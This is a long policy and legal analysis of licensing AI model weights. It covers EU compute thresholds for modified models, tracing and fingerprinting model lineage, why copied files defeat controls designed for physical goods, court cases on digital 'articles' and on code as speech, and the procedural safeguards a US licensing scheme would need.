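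For the original developer, the Commission treats the base model, its checkpoints and its later versions as one model, beginning with the start of the main training run. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The new provider has duties for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of the modified version.

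The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power. A fixed limit would cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones.

The one-third limit is high, as Olmo 3 illustrates. Training the base model took 1.1 × 10^24 operations, so a company that modified it would reach the limit at about 3.7 × 10^23. That is enough to train it on another 1.9 trillion tokens, which would take about 360,000 chip-hours and cost about $725,000. Producing the conversational version takes about 1.5% of the base model's chip-hours, and the reasoning version takes less than 10%. A company that produced the reasoning version would therefore stay well below the limit, even though the change roughly doubled Olmo 3's scores in competition mathematics. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach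 the limit and describes it as forward-looking.

If the company does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.64 × 10^26 operations to train, a third of which is about 1.5 × 10^26. A company that modified Grok 3 without being able to make such an estimate would face a limit about 46 times lower. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore subject its customers to a stricter rule, which gives them a reason to ask for the figure.

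Companies could also avoid the limit by splitting the work. If three companies in turn each added 3.3 × 10^23 operations to Olmo 3, or 30% of the original amount, they would add 90% in total, but none would exceed a third. Even if one company made all three changes, it is unclear whether they would count together. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission did not specify whether successive modifications add up. It advises companies to keep a running total, because the AI Act counts computing cumulatively elsewhere and makes providers responsible for a model over its whole life.

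The two EU thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it. The second company added only 22%, so it is not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the first company never released a model above the threshold. Neither would clearly have the heavier duties. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third figure is only an indication, but that would reduce the certainty that a numerical threshold is meant to provide.

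Other parts of the guidelines are also open to dispute. When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's own online service, the Commission decides case by case which of them made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. Orrick adds that the Commission did not say who must update a model's documentation after a smaller modification. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, even for a change it did not make.

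For licensing, a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute would be too high, because removing a model's safeguards or adding a dangerous skill usually takes far less. An agency concerned about misuse would do better to presume, as BIS did, that every descendant of a licensed model needs a licence, and then exempt those that pass a capability test or whose parent is already public.

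Such a rule would still depend on knowing a model's parents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It found that 99.6% had a model card, a page describing the model, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard way whether other models had shaped theirs, for example through distillation or generated training data. It is also unclear where descent ends. The paper's list of possible derivatives includes fine-tuned versions of a model, its answers, models trained on those answers, and systems that combine several models. An agency could settle most of this by limiting descent to artifacts that contain or modify the parent's weights. It could then often check a suspected copy by comparing the files, since light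 fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. Distilled models would need a separate rule.

### Using the three methods together

The methods work better together than alone. An agency could use compute to identify the models that might need a licence, and capability tests with a fixed budget to exempt the weaker ones. It could then require a licence for anything that contains or modifies the remaining models' weights, and treat a series of transfers or modifications as one. Under that rule, a developer could not avoid a licence by sending 30 files separately or by passing a model through three subsidiaries. The main remaining difficulty would be proving transfers that nobody had recorded.

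Training data with code would still fall outside the rule. The package contains no weights, has used no training operations, cannot be tested and has no parent model. BIS could try to license it as technology under ECRA, but would first have to explain why a package that takes $2.3 million and a cluster of 1,024 chips to use is close enough to a model. For Olmo 3, that argument would come too late because the Allen Institute has already published the data and code.

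## Where does copying break the comparison with physical items?

Once an agency has decided which checkpoints and adapters need a licence, it has to enforce the requirement. For guns, reactor parts and drug ingredients, makers stamp serial numbers on items, dealers record their sales, and inspectors compare stock with the records. Customs officers search shipments, police seize contraband, and manufacturers recall faulty batches. The controlled part is also usually hard to make, so each seizure leaves one fewer in circulation. Model weights, by contrast, are files that anyone who holds them can copy, so seizing one copy may leave others in circulation.

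### How long a copy takes

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. Moonshot stores most of them in about half a byte each, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. Downloading it would take about 21 minutes over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, or about a day and a half over a home line of 100 megabits per second.

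Partial artifacts can be much smaller. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 32 billion weights, at the 1/128 proportion worked out earlier, would contain about 250 million numbers and take up 500 megabytes. Copying it over the 10-gigabit connection would take less than half a second. Each checkpoint, by contrast, is another full-size file for the developer to guard.

Someone who sends model weights still has them afterwards, unlike someone who hands over a centrifuge rotor. If one person has Kimi K3 and everyone with a copy sends it to one more person in each round over a 10-gigabit connection, ten rounds take about three and a half hours and leave 1,024 copies.

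High compliance among license holders gives less protection when the licensed item can be copied. Suppose an agency licenses 20 companies to hold a secret model, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, and one leak can supply everyone. By contrast, if 2% of gun dealers break the rules, the other 98% still keep their guns off the illegal market.

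### Serial numbers and fingerprints

A serial number identifies one gun, and the dealer's records connect that gun to a buyer. Copies of a weight file are identical, so a number calculated from the contents identifies the model but not the copy. Researchers have ways to embed hidden marks in weights before release, so an agency could instead require the developer to put a different mark in each licensed copy. The mark could show which licensee had leaked the file, unless two licensees compared their copies and found the differences.

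Tracing a modified model to its parent is easier. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte file and takes about two minutes. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 public models whose publishers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. The tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and raised no false alarm in the other 107 comparisons. A compressed copy of one model still scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

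An agency would need something like this because developers' labels are incomplete. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent. The site is also growing quickly. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 2,556,240 model records there in early February, and the total had reached about 2.9 million by July.

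But the test was small, and it used models whose publishers had disclosed the models' origins. Other researchers have defeated fingerprints that had seemed robust, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that theirs would stop a determined evader. The tool also has to read the file, so it cannot find a copy on a private server.

Even a close match between two models' weights shows only where a model came from, not who copied the file or whether they had permission. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it. An agency seeking a penalty would need a tested method and an expert willing to defend it in court.

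### Dealer records and stock checks

American gun law makes dealers keep the records because most new guns pass through one, but open weights can spread without a dealer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lets anyone who obtains the weights copy, modify, publish or sell them, though large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement. On the day of the release, customers could use Kimi K3 through seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Eighteen days later the chipmaker Nvidia published a compressed version. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), it scored within one percentage point of the original on each of six tests. AMD and VESSL AI have also published versions, *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* and *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*.

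Moonshot's terms are not unusual. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face carry permissive open-source licences, which let recipients pass the files on. They add that the original developers often have no practical way to monitor what happens to the files afterwards.

The best figures on re-uploading concern models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies repackaged from them, or about 2.4 each. One account published 192 of the originals, and other people turned them into roughly 1,800 copies. The makers and repackagers are mostly different people, and only 24% of makers also redistribute, so an agency that acted against a maker would usually leave the copies online.

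Stock checks can't detect copied weights because copying a file leaves nothing missing, whereas a chemical company can discover a missing drum by counting its stock. A developer with closed weights can instead monitor outgoing data. The 2025 export rule took this approach when it restricted any connection through which someone could extract a whole model within six months. For a file the size of Kimi K3, that threshold is about 99 kilobytes per second, roughly 12,600 times slower than the 10-gigabit connection. Monitoring has to detect the copying while it is happening, whereas an inspector who counts drums can discover a theft weeks later.

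### Borders, seizure and three court cases

A file sent over the internet does not pass through a port where customs officers can inspect it. The US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents, faced this problem in a dispute over clear plastic teeth aligners. ClearCorrect's American office scanned models of patients' teeth and sent the scans to Pakistan, where staff worked out the successive positions of the teeth and sent digital models back for 3D printing. A competitor, Align Technology, complained of patent infringement, and the Commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital models.

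In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed the order. The Commission's statute covers the importation of "articles", which the court held means "material things". According to the opinion, republished by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the judges relied partly on old dictionaries and partly on the statute's remedies. The Commission can have an article seized and forfeited, and the Treasury must then warn the ports about it. The judges thought these powers made no sense for electronic transmissions, so Congress could not have meant "articles" to include them. The Commission pointed out that since 1974 it had also been able to order a company to stop, which would work for files. The court treated this power as a milder alternative to blocking goods at the border, not as an expansion of the Commission's jurisdiction.

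Beise (2016), in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission*, reported that the panel was divided and that the full court declined to rehear the case. The case did not involve data on a disc or thumb drive, so the law might still cover a file that arrives by post.

Criminal courts have had similar trouble with the word "goods". On his last day as a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs in June 2009, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its trading code to a server in Germany. He later took parts of the code to his new employer in Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive. A jury convicted him under two laws, one of which punishes moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise" across state or national borders, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit threw out both convictions. On the stolen-goods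 charge, it reasoned that he had taken nothing tangible and that Goldman could still use its code. It also held that saving the code on a flash drive afterwards did not turn it into stolen goods.

The judges cited an earlier decision in which another court treated payment codes for truck drivers as information because they were "simply sequences of digits." A court could say the same of weights. But a thief who takes a physical object may still be guilty. In 2013 the same court upheld the stolen-goods conviction of a Société Générale trader who had printed out thousands of pages of code, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013). Someone who walked out of a laboratory with a company drive containing the weights would therefore be in a worse legal position than someone who uploaded the same file.

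The third case was about whether a person can hand over a file without copying it. Copyright law lets the owner of a record sell it without the record company's permission, and a company called ReDigi tried to let people resell songs from iTunes in the same way. Its software sent each song to ReDigi's server in small blocks and deleted each block from the seller's computer as it went, so the whole file never existed in two places. The Second Circuit held that storing the song on the server still made a new copy, which infringed copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc* (2018) summarizes the ruling. ReDigi also searched sellers' computers for duplicates, but it could not find one on an unconnected thumb drive. An agency would have the same difficulty if it let a company transfer weights on condition that the company delete its own copy.

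These rulings do not block export controls on weights, because ECRA explicitly covers sending software and technology abroad in any manner. They matter more for other agencies and for new laws. For example, if legislators borrowed the definition of a medical device, which uses the word "article", a developer could cite *ClearCorrect* to argue that a file is not an article. The aligner company won even though courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, which they no longer do.

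### What a later licence requirement cannot undo

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because the weights were on servers it controlled. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from Hugging Face today, the copies held by Nvidia, the seven providers and everyone else who downloaded the weights would still work. A licence requirement imposed after an open release can only restrict future transfers by people the agency can reach. Under the current export rules, it would not restrict even those transfers if the weights were freely published, because of the published exclusion.

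A developer also cannot repair the copies of a model that it has released openly. Most car owners want a recalled brake replaced, but someone who likes a model because it lacks a safeguard has no reason to install the corrected version. The release can put other models at risk too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models that would be harder to find through those models' monitored services.

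Capability can also spread without anyone transferring weights. Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so only text leaves the server. Researchers have done this with 1,000 answers, which at 5,000 characters each would take up about 5 megabytes, roughly 1/300,000 the size of Kimi K3's weights. At the 2025 rule's limit of 99 kilobytes per second, they would transfer in under a minute. Fingerprinting cannot detect the result either, because the new model has its own weights.

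Distillation is a weaker way to copy a model than theft. It passes on only some of the original's ability, and the person doing it needs another model and the chips to train it. The company that owns the original can see the questions arriving and close the account, but it cannot cut off someone who has stolen the weights.

Other developers can also match a closed model without any access to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the June letter. They argue that a government cannot physically contain a deployed commercial model as it can enriched uranium. They are right about containment, but the release is weak evidence that the letter backfired. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the letter could have affected only the timing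 and advertising of the release.

### Where control is still possible

None of this copying can start until someone leaks or publishes the weights. The weights of the leading American models are on servers that belong to a few companies and their cloud providers, and an agency can find, inspect and fine those companies. The size of the files also makes the weights harder to steal. A thief can memorize a password or photograph a formula, but has to keep a connection open for some time to take a terabyte.

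Running a large model is also harder than copying it. Nvidia tested its version of Kimi K3 on eight of its B300 data-centre chips. The file is about 1.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 100 home graphics cards with 16 gigabytes each. Most people who download it will therefore have to rent chips, and the company renting them out can keep records. Rental records do not help with small models. In the 10a Labs collection, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card.

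Hosting sites are another point of control. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, and the second-largest, which made 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Software developers also prefer convenient sources. Of 1,643 applications that use these models, 43% refer in their documentation to Ollama, a service that installs a model with a single command, and 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. An agency that persuaded a few sites to remove a model would make it much less convenient to use, but copies would still be available in several formats on sites that no single company controls.

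Such measures mostly provide a short delay. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best closed ones at only several months. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put it at less than a year and shrinking.

A few months can still matter when the danger is hacking, because software companies can use the time to fix flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an assessment of Kimi K3 by British and American government testers in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results reflect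 what a thief would get from stolen weights rather than what a customer gets. On that evidence, keeping the best weights closed in mid-2026 withheld a real advantage from attackers. But a licensing rule for American weights does not slow down a Chinese developer that publishes its own.

Supporters of licensing can also point out that few people think governments should stop licensing drug companies or enforcing trademarks, even though illegal laboratories keep making fentanyl and counterfeiters keep copying handbags. The comparison is only partly fair because copying weights requires no ingredients. A fentanyl laboratory needs more precursor for every batch, which gives DEA another chance to intervene each time.

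The argument is stronger for businesses that operate openly. The courts ordered ReDigi to shut its service and awarded the record companies $3.5 million, although they did not stop people from copying songs. Banks, cloud providers and software firms would likewise avoid a model that they could not legally use or supply. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would not, and the June letter was specifically about the risk of military-intelligence users.

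### Moving control to the chips

If files are hard to control, governments could control the machines that run them. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that current policy tries to stop weights from circulating, but controls would work better on computing hardware. Chips have most of the properties that weights lack. Each is in one place, a factory can give it a serial number, and few companies can make the advanced ones. Ownership is also concentrated, with about three-quarters of the world's measured AI cluster performance in the United States.

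Gomes's proposal goes further than export licences for chips. A chip could produce a signed report of what it is running, which an outsider could check, a process called attestation. Chips that did not report could be limited in the size of their workloads. Another method keeps weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip, so the machine's owner can run a model but not copy it. Combined with a rule that only one instance may run at a time, this would restore much of what makes a gun part easy to license. A developer could then sell a model to a foreign data centre and know how many copies were in use.

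The encryption has to be in place before the weights leave the developer, so it cannot protect models already published in readable form. For those, Gomes relies on the caps and on logs of training runs. But Gomes also reports that someone can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. A cap high enough to allow ordinary work would not prevent this. To detect it, the authorities would need a log of nearly every job on nearly every chip, including those in laptops, which raises the civil liberties concern that Gomes acknowledges. Older chips without the new features would also stay in use for years.

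People also evade controls on physical items. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 per chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, about five times as many as Ettinger and colleagues used to train the larger Olmo 3, but far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands that developers use to train a leading model. Chip controls therefore look more useful against the training of new leading models than against the use of existing ones, because eight smuggled chips are enough to run Kimi K3.

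### Which licensing tools survive

| Tool | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Possible if the developer marks each licensed copy | Fingerprints can show the parent model, but not who copied it |
| Dealer records | Workable, since few companies hold the file | Only at large hosting sites and cloud companies |
| Stock checks | Replaced by limits on outgoing data | None |
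| Border inspection | Little use, except for drives | Little use |
| Seizure | Useful only if the agency finds every copy | Removes one copy of many |
| Recall | Works for online access, not after a leak | Does not work |
| Scarcity | Lasts until a leak, distillation or a rival's release | Gone for the weights, but the largest models still need scarce chips |

For closed weights, licensing works best on transfers between known organisations, such as a developer sending a checkpoint to a foreign partner or placing a finished model in a data centre abroad. The agency knows both parties, can set security conditions, and can punish a breach. The same is true of transferring an adapter for a secret model.

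For open weights, the only strong point of control is the decision to publish. The agency can reverse a mistaken refusal later, but it cannot take back weights published after a mistaken approval. This gives officials a reason to refuse whenever they are unsure, which hurts the small firms and researchers who would have used the model.

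## Does licensing the release of weights restrict speech?

An agency's last good chance to act on open weights comes just before the developer publishes them. If weights are speech, requiring an official's permission to publish them is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The closest cases are about computer code, first for encryption and later for 3D-printed guns.

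### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government licensed exports of strong encryption software because foreign targets could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the source code, the instructions in English and even the academic paper on the method, though it later dropped its demand about the paper. Bernstein sued. In 1996 the President moved this licensing to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein's case became a challenge to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which Commerce later used for model weights.

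In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and another program must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the majority treated it as expression. The government argued that it was licensing only what the code does. The majority replied that expression keeps its protection even if it also has a function, and noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, which would give speech a function too.

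Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool for building encryption machines, and that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code. He would have let Bernstein bring an as-applied challenge, but not a facial one.

The majority ruled narrowly, giving no opinion on object code and accepting that much software is not expressive. Bernstein had also left one mathematical function out of Snuffle, so the program could not encrypt anything until somebody added it. The judges took this as a sign that he meant it as an explanation rather than a product. Unlike a gun maker, who can argue that an unfinished part is not yet a gun, a programmer can therefore argue that an unfinished program is an idea on paper. But the missing function was easy to find, and Bernstein developed Snuffle partly to show how easily people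 could get around the rules.

The ruling no longer has legal force. The court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Other courts still cite its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. It did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful, because the department had just relaxed them, and it sent the case back for a lower court to review the new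 version.

A third case involved a ban on distribution rather than a licence. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, in both source code and object code. Film studios sued him under a federal copyright law. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both versions were speech, since programmers can learn from either, but upheld the order that kept the program off his website. The court reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, which is not speech. After *Corley*, the government could regulate code more easily if it could show that its only concern was what the code does.

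### The gun files

The closest precedent for licensing weights is a long dispute over files that let a 3D printer make a gun. In both cases the user downloads a file and a machine does the dangerous part. Defense Distributed, the company that won the August 2026 ruling on ghost guns, began posting such files in 2012. They included one for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department told the company it might have exported military technical data without permission. The company took the files down and asked for a formal decision. The department eventually decided that only some of the files needed a licence.

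Defense Distributed sued in Texas in 2015. The trial judge refused to let it publish while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed in 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech. The appeals judges worried that any file posted in the meantime would stay online permanently, even if the company later lost.

The parties settled on June 29, 2018. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas recounts in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) that the department agreed to temporarily exclude the files from its list of military items and approved their release on July 27. The company posted them, but several states sued in Seattle, and a federal judge there blocked the change within days.

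In January 2020 the State and Commerce departments issued two rules that moved many guns, and the technical data about them, to Commerce's control. Commerce's exclusion for published information would have exempted the gun files from licensing, so Commerce withheld it from any file that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to produce a gun, frame or receiver. A person needs a licence to post such a file online. The Seattle court blocked the State Department's rule, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. In 2023 the Texas judge dismissed the company's claims about the export rules because the State Department no longer regulated the files and the company had not sued Commerce. No appeals court has yet decided whether Commerce's rule violates the First Amendment.

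Commerce's definition is much narrower than ATF's test for unfinished gun parts. It covers a file that is ready to load into the machine, but apparently not a design that someone must first convert into printer instructions. If BIS wrote the same rule for AI, the rule would cover a complete set of weights that ordinary software can load, including a base model, a late checkpoint or a compressed copy. It would not cover an adapter posted alone, even though a user could combine it with a public base model in minutes.

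### The Third Circuit's test

In November 2018, New Jersey instead made it a crime to distribute, to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law, and courts in Texas and New Jersey spent years disagreeing about which of them should hear the case.

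The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) finally reached the speech question on February 12. The three judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but rejected the idea that it covers all code. Whoever claims protection must show that the regulation burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Judge Cheryl Krause listed what a court should examine:

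- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- its purpose
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause thought the comparison of code to sheet music in *Junger* was wrong, because playing music is always expressive, while some code only makes a machine work. She also rejected the company's argument that its files were speech because they were information. She compared the files to navigation charts, which courts have treated as products, like compasses, even though they convey information.

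The company lost because its complaint listed file types and asserted that every file had artistic and political value, but did not explain what the files were. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add details, which it refused. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the ruling as a broad victory for regulation. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes it mostly to technicalities. The foundation is right that the judges did not decide whether gun files are speech. But the ruling helps regulators, since a publisher in that court's territory must now prove expressive use before the government has to justify the regulation.

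The judges also found New Jersey's wording clear enough. A prosecutor must prove that a file can program a printer to make a gun, which is a question of fact even if experts disagree about a particular file. An agency could write a similar test for weights, such as whether they run on ordinary software and reach a stated score. Such a test would be safer than ATF's list of eight factors, which the Texas judge found too vague in August 2026.

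The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when to consider what code does. Under the Sixth Circuit's *Junger* decision, a court treats source code as covered by the First Amendment, then considers its function when deciding how much regulation to allow. Under the Third Circuit's test, a purely functional file is not covered at all. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices asked New Jersey to respond and that the state filed its brief on November 25. The Court had not announced a decision by early December.

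### Three positions on weights

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are not speech. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it with software. Their main function is to make a computer produce answers. He accepts that people can learn from a set of weights, but says this does not make weights speech, just as a padlock is not speech because people can learn how it works by taking it apart. He allows for exceptions, since somebody might publish weights as a protest against regulation. Users may also have a right to use a model even if the file is not speech, just as the government could not ban a video game.

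Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argue that no person writes the weights, since an algorithm sets them during training. They also argue that a model's answers are not usually anyone's expression, because developers build models to produce almost anything, including opinions that neither they nor the user holds. Alex Mark, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights.

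*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the main opposing case. Paradis separates the algorithms, which are instructions, from the weights, which he considers data. The weights of a language model represent a huge collection of human writing that its developers select. Courts protect an editor's choice of what to include in an anthology, and in 2024 the Supreme Court extended similar reasoning to social media feeds that companies curate with algorithms. Paradis thinks it does not matter that people cannot read the weights, because they cannot read the grooves and pits of a CD either.

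Paradis's comparison of model weights to a CD is weak. A CD player reproduces the recorded song, but a model does not reproduce the writing it learned from, as he partly concedes. His argument about editing is stronger. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and an official who refused a licence because of that difference would clearly be censoring a point of view. An official who refused one because the model can break into computers would not be doing so, or at least not in the same way. So the reason for the refusal may matter more than what kind of file the weights are.

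The answer could also differ from one component to another. Training data and code have the strongest claim to protection, since the data is largely text that people wrote and can read, and the code is the kind of source code that *Junger* protects. Compute counts, capability tests and tracing to a parent model also all fail to cover this package. The Allen Institute published its intermediate checkpoints so that others could study how training works. Under the Third Circuit's test, it could describe how researchers use the checkpoints in their research, whereas a company that sells a finished model to a bank could not describe such a use. An adapter that only improves a model's ability to call other software would be hard to describe as anyone's message.

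Commerce would have to argue in court that weights are not speech, which is slightly awkward because it has classified them as technology, a kind of information. It could respond that courts have treated navigation charts as products even though they contain information. However, the chart cases Krause cited were about whether publishers were liable for defective charts, not whether they needed permission to publish them.

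Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The outcome of *Bernstein* supports his advice. The government asked the judges to limit their ruling to source code and leave the controls on encryption hardware, object code and technology in place. The judges refused to edit the regulations line by line, so the government lost on all the controls.

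### One rule under two levels of scrutiny

If weights are even partly speech, a court must decide how strictly to review a restriction on them. For example, Congress could require a licence to publish the weights of any model that completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in at least half of its attempts. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the strongest closed models would have met that threshold, but Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts, would not have.

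Courts use intermediate scrutiny when a law regulates what something does and restricts speech only as a side effect. The government must have an important purpose that is unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict much more speech than it needs to, though it does not have to choose the least restrictive measure. Preventing attacks on hospitals and banks is clearly important, and the example rule depends on what the model can do to a network. The government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", as the Sixth Circuit put it in *Junger*, and that the rule will actually reduce them. The test results would help show that the harms are real. Showing that the rule would reduce them is harder because the developers of the strongest closed models do not publish their weights anyway, and the rule would not bind a Chinese developer. The government would probably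 still win if it could point to an American developer that was about to publish.

Strict scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech because of its content, and Paradis would apply it here. The government would need a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored rule, so the developer could win by showing that a milder measure would work about as well. For example, the developer could offer to delay publication by a few months while software companies used the model to find and fix flaws in their products. The government could reply that many organisations never install the fixes and that attackers would keep the weights permanently. Paradis notes that the government sometimes wins under strict scrutiny in national security cases, but permanently refusing a licence would be hard to defend if the developer had offered such a delay.

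SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely dangerous abilities or to take precautions against misuse. Salib and colleagues concluded that the bill would survive intermediate scrutiny. They thought it would fail that test if officials rejected every certificate without reading it or set a standard they knew nobody could meet. The example rule would have a similar problem if it covered every checkpoint and adapter regardless of score, since most of them could not carry out the attack.

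### The safeguards for a licensing scheme

A licensing scheme for speech can be unconstitutional even if the government may restrict the speech itself. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's system for licensing newspaper boxes on pavements, because the mayor could refuse a permit by stating that granting it was not in the public interest. Officials with that much freedom can punish a newspaper they dislike, and newspapers may censor themselves to avoid being punished. The publisher did not have to prove that the mayor had ever used the system this way.

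The procedural safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor, rather than the speaker, must also go to court to stop the speech and prove that the restriction is justified. Judges disagree about whether this last requirement applies to every licensing scheme, because some applicants have enough at stake to sue on their own.

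The encryption export rules in *Bernstein* failed because they lacked clear standards, a firm deadline for decisions and judicial review. Officials could refuse a licence if an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a test the judges thought placed hardly any limit on officials. The officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could appeal only within the department, and the regulations ruled out judicial review.

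The presumption against prior restraint has a narrow exception for national security. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, about a secret history of the Vietnam War, two justices whose votes were needed for the majority would have allowed a prior restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin found that a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb met a standard of this kind. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An agency trying to stop the release of weights would have to prove that the particular model posed a similar danger, and its case would weaken as soon as another developer published a comparable model.

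Measured against these safeguards, both American attempts to license AI models fall short:

| Safeguard | 2025 rule on weights | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Clear on which models were covered, but not on how to overcome a presumption of refusal | None published |
| Prompt decision | 90 days, with no deadline after referral to the President | The same for licence applications; the requirement itself had no end date |
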